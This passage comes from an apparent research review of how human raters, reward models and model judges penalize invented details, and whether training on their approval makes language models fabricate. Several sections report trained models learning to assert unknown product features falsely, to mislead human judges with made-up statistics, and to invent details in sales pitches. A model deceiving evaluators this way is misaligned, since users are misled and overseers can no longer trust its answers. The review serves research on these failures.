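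That could mean raters care little about accuracy. The weight would also be low if the people giving scores overlooked the errors, or if the people marking errors often got them wrong. Hosking and colleagues' second experiment shows that the marking was poor. They instructed models to write in different styles and checked a sample of the results themselves. In the models' ordinary style, crowd workers flagged factual errors in 4.3% of texts, while the researchers flagged them in 20.3%. In an authoritative, persuasive style, the crowd's rate fell to 2.2% and the researchers' rose to 24.6%. In a cautious style, the rates were much closer, at 7.1% and 12.5%.

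Even if every flag was correct, crowd workers caught only about a fifth of the faulty texts in the ordinary style and a tenth in the assertive one, compared with over half in the cautious one. The written instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers' percentages are based on roughly 60 texts per style, of which only about a dozen were faulty in the ordinary and assertive styles. Still, a difference between a fifth and a tenth matters for training. In the illustrative biography, an invented prize broke even at a detection rate of about 14%, so changing the tone from ordinary to assertive could have been enough to turn it from a loss into a gain.

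Assertive texts also scored higher overall, with a correlation of 0.68 between rated assertiveness and rated quality. Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertiveness raises the score or good answers sound more assertive. When they deliberately varied the style, the assertive texts gained slightly and the cautious ones scored lowest, though the models also refused more requests in the cautious style. If the effect is causal, a confident tone makes raters like an answer more and makes them less likely to notice an invented detail in it.

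Raters' general impressions also seem to affect which errors they report. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text under the wrong prompt. Crowd workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also flagged more factual errors in them, even though the facts had not changed. The same effect would lead raters to flag fewer errors in a well-written biography than in a clumsy one, even if both listed the same made-up prize.

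### Missing an error one knows to be an error

People overlook errors even when they know the facts. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested the Moses illusion, in which people answer a distorted question as if nothing were wrong, on 914 people in four experiments. They warned participants that some questions had no answer, and gave every question an option for saying so. In the first experiment, participants still fell for 49% of the distorted questions. In the second, the researchers also asked participants directly for the correct names, such as which biblical figure took the animals onto the ark. Among questions for which a participant could supply the right name, the rate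 was still 52%.

In the third experiment, paying participants for accuracy made them only slightly better at noticing distorted questions. Some participants gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They failed to notice 8.1 of 20 distorted questions on average, 16% fewer than the 9.6 missed by participants who were paid a flat fee. Paying raters for accuracy may therefore help less than one would hope if they still read for the gist.

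The illusion depends on the wrong name being plausible. In earlier research that Speckmann and Unkelbach review, it disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses, which fits the earlier assumption that raters catch blatant inventions and let subtle ones pass. They also report that the error rate dropped from about 52% to 27% when researchers put the wrong name at the start of a statement and asked whether it was true. This suggests a limit to the comparison with raters, since answering a trivia question distracts people from the premise, whereas a rater is at least supposed to be judging the text.

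Invented references show that errors also survive outside the laboratory, where people have more time and more at stake. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) searches four large collections of papers for citations that match no known work and counts them. Some of these are typing or matching errors, so the study uses the rate before language models came into use as a baseline and treats the later excess as a sign of hallucination. That excess consists of references that got past the people who wrote and checked the papers. It can't show how often people catch invented references, because the ones they caught and removed no longer appear in the papers.

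### What happens when people notice

People can miss many errors and still severely penalize the ones they catch. In an extreme case from *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), bilingual annotators and translators marked the errors in English-to-German translations and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. As an attention check, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". The average score fell from 79.5 to 52.6, and the original passage outscored the damaged one 86% of the time. Annotators marked the random words only 56% of the time, so some evidently lowered the score without marking the error.

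One visible error thus lowered the rating by more than a quarter of the scale, which supports the view that *L* can be large and that plausible inventions are penalized little because *p* is small. But the comparison overstates this, because random words make a passage harder to use as well as easier to fault, whereas a biography with a false prize still reads well. The annotators were also severe partly because their tutorial told them to give 80 to a translation with one minor error and 20 to one with a very wrong phrase.

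Ordinary users seem to react more mildly. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps by matching four translated messages to pictures. Two of the translations contained errors. Visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither clumsy wording nor fluent mistranslations, those with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy wording, and those with good Spanish noticed both.

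Afterwards, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 among those who had seen fluent mistranslations that did no harm, 2.90 among those whose mistranslations pointed to the wrong picture, and 2.81 among those who had seen clumsy but harmless wording. Visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, so those who were pointed to the wrong picture had direct evidence of a problem. Both drops from 3.00 are statistically significant, but neither is large enough to make a single fabrication not worth the risk. Every group saw errors, though, so the experiment doesn't measure how far trust falls compared with a translator that makes none. The stakes were also low, and someone who missed a flight because of a mistranslation might be less forgiving.

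The pattern still favors fluent errors by a model seeking approval. Clumsy wording that misled nobody reduced people's willingness to reuse the tool at least as much as a fluent mistranslation that led them to the wrong picture.

### Votes for citations that don't support the claim

Raters may be more careless in a laboratory task than with their own questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from people who had asked the questions themselves. On their public website, two anonymous models with web search answer a user's question, and the user can vote for the better answer. They gathered about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes over seven weeks in 2025, and used an extended Bradley-Terry model to estimate which features of an answer are associated with winning.

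Users preferred answers with more citations, so Miroyan and colleagues examined the citations in about 800 conversations. A language model split the answers into claims and judged whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so one more unit of either, on the study's normalized scale, multiplies an answer's odds of being preferred by about 1.3. The coefficient for contradicting citations didn't differ significantly from zero.

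An irrelevant citation differs from an invented fact, because the claim may be true and the page usually exists. But in some of the cases that Miroyan and colleagues inspected, models came close to inventing facts by fabricating a connection between source and claim or subtly departing from what the source says. Users apparently rewarded answers that looked supported by evidence and seldom opened the links. The analysis is correlational, so users may have been responding to other virtues of answers with many citations. The estimate for contradicting citations can't be distinguished from zero, but that doesn't rule out a real penalty.

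In the same data, the reward for extra material seems to depend on the question. Users generally preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.33, but the coefficient was only 0.16 when they wanted to look up a fact. If this pattern holds, padding would earn less reward in an answer about which prize the chemist won than in a biography of her.

### What translation assessment adds

Translation agencies have long had to decide how many errors a text may contain, and their practice provides evidence from outside chatbots about the shape of the penalty. Gladkoff, Han and Gasova (2025), in *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation*, asked quality managers at three large organizations how many minor errors would be acceptable in one page, two pages and so on up to 20. They told the managers to answer by intuition, not calculation.

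One organization would accept two errors in two pages and five in five pages, but only seven in ten pages and eight in 20. The accepted count *E* grows with length *x* roughly as

$$E(x) = a\,\ln(1+bx),$$

a curve that rises quickly at first and then flattens. It explains about 95% of the variation in that organization's answers. A rule that allows a fixed number of errors per page explains only 4%, although a straight line that doesn't have to start at zero would explain about 78%. Another institutional client described the same intuition for major errors. One is enough to fail a single page, but a seven-page sample should fail at three or four, not at seven.

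This curve alone does not show that the penalty is nonlinear, because it describes how tolerance changes with *length*, while first-error tolerance concerns how the penalty changes with the *number of errors* in a text of fixed length. Inferring one from the other requires an assumption about how much total penalty the managers allow for a text of a given length. If they allow an amount proportional to length, a convex penalty that rises exponentially with the number of errors, *e*^(*k*/*a*) − 1, produces exactly the logarithmic curve. But if the allowance itself grows logarithmically, a linear penalty produces the same curve, and if the allowance grows even more slowly, a concave penalty can too.

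Gladkoff and colleagues lean toward a concave penalty when they explain the result. They compare it to the Weber-Fechner law, which holds that people notice a given change less when the stimulus is already stronger. On that account, readers penalize the first error in a clean text most and each later one less, which is the reverse of first-error tolerance. They also appeal to the mental effort of coping with repeated errors, which could make readers penalize later ones more. The survey results can't show which account is right.

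It also covers much longer texts than a typical chatbot answer. In the organization's figures, the curve begins to flatten after about five pages, or 1,250 words, and Gladkoff and colleagues consider samples under 250 words too small for their formula. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024), which first presented the nonlinear scoring model, recommends statistical quality control for very small samples, starting from a single sentence. The managers were also stating a policy, and someone who says she would accept one error per page may behave differently when she reads an actual page.

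Kocmi and colleagues observed actual ratings and found that, among formulas that subtract a fixed amount for each error, the best match to annotators' scores subtracted 4.8 times as much for a major error as for a minor one. Scores correlated more strongly with the raw number of major errors (−0.52) than with that number divided by the passage's length (−0.37). Minor errors and omissions showed the same pattern. An error seems to lower the score about as much in a long passage as in a short one, which counts against the idea that Wu and Aji's raters were responding to the density of errors.

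However, Kocmi and colleagues compared only linear formulas, so they didn't test whether a curved one would fit better. Such a test would have been difficult with their data, because the two groups of annotators marked an average of 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage, so relatively few passages had the three or four needed to show a curve. The annotators also marked errors before giving a score, so the formula describes how much they penalized errors they had already noticed. A convex penalty could still arise while readers are looking for errors, if the first error made them suspicious and helped them find the second.

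The two translation studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. A fixed penalty per error, with an allowance that grows slowly with length, would fit both. The evidence for first-error tolerance would then come only from Wu and Aji's 100-word answers, where the experts' curve and GPT-4's bend in the direction it predicts, but not by enough to rule out a straight line. There is better support for a single invention being penalized lightly than for later ones being penalized more. Distinguishing a bend as large as the experts' from a straight line, at two standard errors, would take roughly 1,700 expert comparisons for each type of answer instead of 33.

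## Tests of reward models and model judges

Measuring how the penalty for a fabrication varies with its size would take thousands of comparisons by human experts, but an automatic rater can make that many cheaply. Reward models and model judges also now supply much of the training signal, so their leniency directly affects what a model learns. Researchers test them much as they test human raters, by planting errors in good answers.

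### One false sentence in a long answer

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, built such a test for answers much longer than a short biography. They chose 100 prompts at random, leaving out mathematical reasoning, where an inserted error would break the logic. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 wrote answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4o then wrote a false statement to fit the surrounding text. The researchers inserted it into one copy of the answer and inserted a similar true statement at the same point in the other copy.

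The matched sentence gives the two copies about the same amount of detail, so a rater's preference for extra material would not favor either one. In the running example, the rater would compare a biography that names a real prize with one that names a false prize.

Huang and colleagues made a second set with harmful phrases instead of false facts, bringing the total to 7,200 pairs. They tested GPT-4o as a model judge and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on the pairs. GPT-4o was fairly accurate on answers of 1,000 or 2,000 tokens but generally got worse as answers got longer, and it missed more errors in the middle of an answer than at either end. The Skywork model's accuracy depended less on length but was higher when the error came near the end. The researchers suggest that this is because the texts in its training pairs start with the same prompt and differ only later. If these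 patterns hold more widely, GPT-4o would be most likely to miss an invented prize in the middle of a long answer, and the Skywork model would be most likely to miss one near the beginning.

It isn't clear how many errors each answer contained. According to the paper, the number of insertions rose with length, at one per 1,000 tokens, to keep their density constant. An 8,000-token answer would then contain eight false statements, and the test would never isolate a single error in a long text. But the total of 7,200 pairs suggests one error per pair: one pair for each insertion point makes 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 pairs per prompt, and there were 100 prompts with two kinds of insertion. Reporting accuracy by the error's position also makes more sense if there is only one error. In that case, density fell as the answers grew, which could explain part of GPT-4o's decline. Either way, the test doesn't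 compare one error with three in the same answer, which a test of first-error tolerance would have to do. Both raters also date from 2024.

### When the false answer has the better style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) set correctness against style. For 183 general questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a corrupted version of it, and human annotators confirmed that the first was right and the second wrong. GPT-4o also rewrote both so that each came in three styles: a summary of about 40 tokens, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with headings and bold type. Pairing every correct version with every corrupted one gives nine comparisons per question.

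The table shows how often four of the nearly 40 models tested gave the true answer the higher reward. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | True answer has richer style | Same style | False answer has richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 86.2% | 75.4% | 52.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 93.3% | 69.6% | 16.8% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 72.9% | 82.7% | 80.3% |

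The Skywork model favored the true answer four times in five when both answers had the same style, but it favored the false answer two times in three when that answer was longer or better formatted. SOLAR, a chat model used as a reward model, did not have this bias.

The comparison with equal styles shows whether a rater penalizes falsehood at all. The last column is closer to the choice a language model faces when it knows of no real prize and can either invent one or write a plainer biography. Fabrication then raises the expected score if the appeal of the extra material, *b*, exceeds the expected penalty. It usually did for two of the four raters in the table, Skywork and Eurus, and for most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. However, two of the three pairings behind that column compared a 40-token true answer with a false one about ten times as long, so *b* was much larger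 than the appeal of a single invented sentence.

Raters' votes are one source of the bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite earlier findings that the longer answer wins 56–63% of comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models turn this mild tendency into a strong one. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model that picked the true answer 42.4% of the time when the false one had the richer style, a figure that also covers the benchmark's code, mathematics and safety questions. They then estimated how each training pair affected the model's errors, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model, which raised the figure to 56.6%.

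But accuracy with equal styles barely changed (70.6% to 69.1%), and accuracy when the true answer had the richer style fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The retrained model relied less on style but had become no better at recognizing errors. In the condition for fabrication, the new weights lowered *b* and left the penalty about the same. The lower *b* alone could stop some fabrications from producing a net gain in reward. Wang and colleagues describe a series of models trained on 26 million curated pairs as the most robust to length and formatting.

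### Planted errors and natural ones

In both tests, a language model wrote the errors on request. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared such errors with ones that models make on their own. The researchers collected nine widely used models' answers to real users' questions. For some answers, the models were instructed to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o labeled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Each test item combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which it disagreed with GPT-4o.

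Reward models did worst when all the inaccurate answers contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues concluded that reward models are good at detecting induced errors, meaning those made on instruction, though they give no figure for the difference. Using only natural errors would have left too few items, so the published test combines 213 natural items with 269 induced ones. On this test, the best rater listed chose the accurate answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4 and 75.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

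A plausible explanation is that a model must have learned a fact to falsify it deliberately. The planted error then contradicts something well documented, so a rater trained on similar text can detect it. The model may also make the error too obvious. One of the benchmark's inaccurate answers about cricket awards a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. A natural error is more likely where the model hasn't learned the fact and generates a plausible guess. A judge trained on much the same text may not have learned the fact either, and may rate the same guess as plausible. The obscure chemist's prize is an error of this kind, so tests with planted errors may overstate how often raters would catch it.

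The labeling adds to the problem. If GPT-4o overlooked an error in an answer, that answer could not be used as an inaccurate one and might have been used as the accurate one, so the natural errors in the benchmark are mostly ones that a capable judge can recognize. In the illustrative biography, with a detection rate of 20% instead of 10%, inventing a prize no longer raised the expected reward. A benchmark that doubled the apparent detection rate could therefore make a lenient rater look strict enough to discourage fabrication.

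Planted errors can also make a judge look worse than it is. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, had models write true and false answers about short Turkish Wikipedia passages. At first, the model judge GLM seemed to choose the true answer only 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English test, and the gap persisted when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. The cause was a setting that cut off one model's answers after five tokens. Most of its false answers were just an unfinished opening such as "of course", and 12% repeated the true answer. Several statistical checks missed the fault, and someone found it only by reading the answers.

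With the setting corrected, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the true answer 99–100% of the time. They are the newest judges in the tests described here, but the sample was small and the false answers plainly contradicted the passage. Ballı points out that errors made by a fixed rule, such as replacing one number with another, are easier to verify because a program can compare the two texts. But such errors can look unnatural, so a test built from them may still overstate how well judges detect the errors models make.

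### Ranking the true answer first is not enough

All of these benchmarks mainly count how often a rater ranks the true answer first. A score lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5, whereas reinforcement learning responds to the size of the lead.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a reward model scores three answers about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer, which says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scores 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer false but lowers the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding the words "highlighting the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false answer raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

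A benchmark would count the first comparison as a success. But suppose a developer trains on these scores with a KL coefficient of 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used in their main training runs, so β = 20. Training to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of the correct answer against its one-word corruption by *e*^0.2, about 1.2, and the odds of the longer false answer against the correct one by *e*^3.6, about 37. This one example was chosen to illustrate a weakness, so it doesn't show how large the lead usually is.

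A rater with higher ranking accuracy can even be worse at discouraging fabrication. One rater might always score the true biography 0.01 higher than the one with the false prize. Its accuracy is 100%, but its penalty is too small to offset a false prize that adds 0.10 in appeal. Another might score the true biography one point higher in 60% of cases and 0.1 lower in the rest. Its accuracy is only 60%, but its average penalty of 0.56 more than offsets the 0.10. A large average penalty isn't sufficient either, because strong optimization can favor the inventions that this rater fails to penalize. To predict what training will do, a researcher needs to know how the penalties are distributed, including how many are close to zero.

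Part of *RewardBench 2* does measure how far right answers outscore wrong ones, using questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a reward model scores "green" far above "red" but "red" only slightly above a wrong answer, a language model trained on those scores gains more by switching from "red" to "green" than by switching from the wrong answer to "red". The top 21 raters scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part. The same weakness would matter for biographies if phrasing changed the reward by half a point and falsely crediting someone with a prize changed it by 0.07.

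Malik and colleagues also checked how well benchmark scores predict results in use. Across 113 reward models, scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-N sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks the drafts. The relationship was much looser for reinforcement learning. Nine reward models with scores from about 50 to 69 produced language models of nearly equal quality, while three with scores from 69 to 73 produced worse ones. Malik and colleagues attribute the worse results to a mismatch, since these three reward models and the language model they trained came from different base models. The results show that accuracy is not sufficient, but they don't show that the size of the lead was the missing factor. Malik and colleagues measured performance on general tasks and did not count fabrications.

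Model judges that score each answer separately often give different answers the same score. In the main benchmark of Huang and colleagues, which ranks whole answers by quality, GPT-4.1 was right 74.6% of the time when it chose among answers and 53.1% when it scored them one by one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 40.8%. Much of the drop comes from counting ties as failures. That rule is harsh for a benchmark, but if the scores serve as the reward, a tie means that the worse answer earns as much reward as the better one.

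### How large the penalty can be

The best evidence against leniency comes from judges that score one answer at a time. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took good answers to 50 questions, added a factual error to each and had model judges score them from 1 to 10. GPT-5.1's average score fell from 9.20 to 3.38, Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22 and GPT-4o's from 9.12 to 4.00. Making the answers wordier lowered GPT-4o's average by only about 0.3.

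These averages include any errors the judges missed, so they measure the expected penalty directly. If a judge took five points off for every invented detail, few details would add enough to the score to make up for it. But Gao and colleagues gave the judges detailed criteria and asked them to reason before scoring, which probably made them stricter. The errors were planted, and the study did not vary how serious they were. An error in the main point of an answer should lower the score far more than a false prize in the last sentence of a biography. The researchers also say that they kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge still gave it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's later average of 4.00.

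*Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did vary error severity, but with translation metrics instead of chatbot judges. They inserted a minor or a major error into the first segment of a translation, then extended the passage with up to four correct segments of one or two sentences each. Their main test used MetricX-24 QE, a model trained to predict a translation's quality without a reference translation.

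One metric's score for an error-free passage fell by 4 to 8 points out of 100 as the passage grew from one segment to five. The standard scoring scheme deducts 4 points for a minor error, so the metric penalized the added correct text about as much as one or two minor errors. A minor error in the first segment made little difference to this decline, while a major one reduced it. Zhang and colleagues infer that minor errors give the metric a much weaker signal than major ones. A second metric, based on a fine-tuned language model, showed no consistent pattern.

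MetricX was trained on few long passages without errors, so it learned to predict errors in long text. A reward model with this bias would give long answers lower scores whether or not they contained anything false. Chatbot reward models tend to have the opposite bias and reward length. In both cases, the score of an answer with a fabricated detail depends partly on the answer's length, not only on whether the detail is true.

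None of the studies reported here varies the number of errors shown to a current frontier judge. The only direct comparison of one error with three is still the 2023 ratings by GPT-4 and Claude-1. Researchers could run a new experiment with the matched sentences from the needle test. They could write versions of the same answer with zero, one, two or three natural errors, put a true statement of equal length wherever an error is left out, and record the scores as well as the rankings.

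## Training experiments: does optimizing for approval increase fabrication?

Ratings of finished answers can show that an invented detail would earn a good score. To find out whether a model learns to invent details, researchers have to train it on such scores and compare it with the original model. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Bullshit* with a shopping assistant whose customers couldn't check its claims.

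### A sales assistant nobody can check

In each scenario, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions, and sees only the prices. The assistant also has a table listing eight features of each product. The customer asks for one feature, such as an OLED screen. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of the 1,200 scenarios, for 3,600 in total. The table lists the feature as present in the cheapest product in one version, absent in another and unspecified in the third. Another language model then recorded whether each answer claimed that the cheapest product had the feature, denied it or left it open.

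The assistants were Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small open models from 2023 and 2024. An earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes their training. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and chose one conversation from each pair according to how satisfied it was at the end. At that point it had not learned whether the product had the feature, so by design it could almost never detect a false "yes".

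The table shows how often each assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Abstention almost disappeared. When the table didn't specify the feature, Llama-3-8b left the matter open 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% after.

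For Llama-3-8b, the odds of a false "yes" rose about 21-fold when the feature was unspecified and 16-fold when it was absent. With the weak KL penalty used in the earlier calculation, a reward gap of about 0.03 would be enough to produce increases this large.

Liang and colleagues argue that training increased false claims most where the assistant didn't know the truth. That would fit the expectation that models are most inclined to fabricate when they lack knowledge, but the result depends on how the increase is measured. The odds of a false claim rose more when a feature was unspecified than when it was absent, but the rate of false claims grew fourfold in the unspecified cases and nearly sixfold in the absent ones.

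### Does the model still know?

Like DeVilling, Liang and colleagues borrow Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth, but they also try to measure it. Their Bullshit Index compares a model's claim about a statement, *y* (1 for "true", 0 for "false"), with its internal estimate *c* of the probability that the statement is true. To get *c*, they put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and read off the probability of the first token of its reply. The index is

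$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(c, y)|,$$

where *r* is the correlation between estimates and claims. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the estimates. An index near 0 means that they follow the estimates closely, or reliably reverse them, as a consistent liar's would.

Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model asserted features much more often, even when its own estimate of their likelihood was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still mostly distinguish true from false, but that its statements no longer reliably reflected this.

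The index can also rise because a model lowers its threshold for making a claim, without becoming indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's estimates of the chance that each of ten products has a feature are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If it claims the feature whenever its estimate is above 50%, the index is 0.13. If it lowers the threshold to 10%, it claims the feature for nine products and the index rises to 0.48, although every claim still depends on the estimate. Under the condition for adding a detail, the threshold should fall when raters catch fewer errors. A lower threshold also fits the table better than indifference does, because a fully indifferent assistant would say "yes" equally often in all three rows. The raters couldn't reward the honesty that remained, so it presumably came from earlier training.

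The effect carried over only weakly to other tasks. Unverified claims, as rated by a model judge, rose by 55.6% in the shopping scenarios, by 9.4% in scenarios with other kinds of assistant and by 4.2% on political questions. In *RLHS*, Llama-3-8b's average score on a set of hallucination tests fell only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.43.

The experiment shows that optimization can exploit a rater who never catches a false claim. It can't show what happens when the rater catches one in five, or when the model is much larger. Customers also hoped for a "yes", so inventing a feature was hard to separate from agreeing with the user. The false-claim rate was 84.5%, so fabrications were far from sparse. And because each answer contained only one decisive claim, the experiment couldn't test whether a second or third fabrication would be penalized more than the first.

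### When raters catch more

For *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues also trained a second version of the assistant, using comparisons the simulated customer made after learning whether the purchase met its requirement. Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other, in ten scenarios. Right after the conversation, they rated the two about equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once they learned what they had bought, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% with the first assistant and 23% with the second.

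Because the two assistants differed mainly in what their raters knew, comparing them gives better causal evidence than comparing a model before and after training, but it covers only two extremes. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tests the range between them and reports that models lied more as the detector caught fewer lies during labeling, sharply with one training algorithm and mildly with another. In a similar setup, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) warns that a cheap labeler who usually prefers deceptive answers can increase undetected deception. Both designs assume that the labeler likes falsehoods, so they test the effect of detection, not whether raters like fabrications.

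Missed errors do much less harm when errors don't make an answer more appealing. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on code with deliberately corrupted rewards. With 5% of correct programs wrongly rejected, raising the share of wrong programs approved from 5% to 50% lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. Being wrong did not make a program more likely to be approved, so correct programs still earned more reward on average. The score fell to 0.781 only when the checker also rejected half the correct programs.

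The corrupted approvals were also random, so the model had no pattern to learn. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such noise, concludes that the harm depends less on the error rate than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors a checker misses. Raters who regularly miss plausible but invented names and dates would give the model such a pattern.

### Wrong answers that people believe

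In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of trained models with about 7 billion parameters. In one task, QuALITY, the model reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. A person with access to the story then has three minutes to decide which answer is correct. In the other task, APPS, the model writes a program, and a person has ten minutes to judge it.

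For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

After training, people approved more of the model's answers, although accuracy barely changed. On QuALITY questions that both versions of the model got wrong, false approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and by a similar amount with the second. On APPS, they rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the QuALITY raters earned twice as much for a correct judgment and used the full three minutes.

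The detection rate for wrong answers on QuALITY fell from 59% to 35%. If the loss for a detected error stays the same, the expected penalty for an error falls by about 40%. The simple condition for adding a detail assumes a fixed detection rate, but a model that learns to make errors harder to spot also lowers the expected penalty for the next one.

Both versions of the QuALITY model fabricated evidence. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained version's fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, whereas the trained version produced convincing ones, such as made-up statistics. They didn't report how many fabrications each version produced, so the result doesn't show whether training made fabrication more common.

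### What the re-examination found

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll tried to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the truncated examples as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story.

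A model in that position can't learn to be right and isn't rewarded for it, so it can only become more persuasive. When the critics reran the original code, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of its answers. On APPS, the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

The critics repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both the reward model and the model being trained. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

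They attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy slipped, entirely to the missing text. But when they brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model and kept the other changes, the pattern did not return, even though accuracy stayed near chance. The new model or the new prompting must therefore account for part of the difference. They also didn't repeat the human ratings. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing in the other 28% of cases, which is what the false-approval rate measures.

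The ICLR Blogposts critique agrees that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, calling this clearly true in theory and saying that it has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. The critics question whether this experiment reveals much about standard training on paid annotators' judgments, and they think the reported effects are probably inflated. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits on the judges were deliberate, since real raters also judge with limited information, and that judges in earlier research hadn't been shown the full story either. The critics object that the paper never mentions these choices and that the earlier judges had other help.

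The critics are right that the experiment can't be used as evidence about ordinary training. But its flaws happen to recreate the case of the obscure chemist, where the model doesn't know the answer and the rater can't check it. Under those conditions, training produced persuasive arguments with invented support, as theory predicts. Neither side measured how often those conditions occur in ordinary training.

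### Ordinary preference data

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) trained seven open models on preference pairs drawn from a widely used collection. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' answers for factuality from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted scores below 5 as hallucinations.

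The hallucination rate rose in five models, for example from 18.2% to 23.8% in Qwen2-7B. It fell in the two models with the highest initial rates, from 42.4% to 30.2% in Qwen3-8B and from 43.2% to 40.0% in Llama-3.2-1B. The average across all seven went from 22.0% to 22.1%. In a trial of reward designs, the false-claim rate rose slightly in the judge-trained arm, from 61.9% to 65.4%.

Chaduvula and colleagues attribute the increases to preferences for fluent, confident answers, but this comparison doesn't isolate that cause. All seven models had already been instruction-tuned, so the starting rates may reflect earlier preference training. A biography with ten true claims and one false prize would also probably score well above 5, so the rate could stay flat even if small fabrications became more common.

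El and Zou (2025) give examples of small fabrications in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts from source texts. Twenty simulated readers chose between two drafts without seeing the source, and El and Zou fine-tuned each model on the winning drafts. One version of the training also taught the models to predict the readers' comments. After this version, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description doesn't mention silicone, and a post about a bombing gave 80 deaths where the article reported at least 78.

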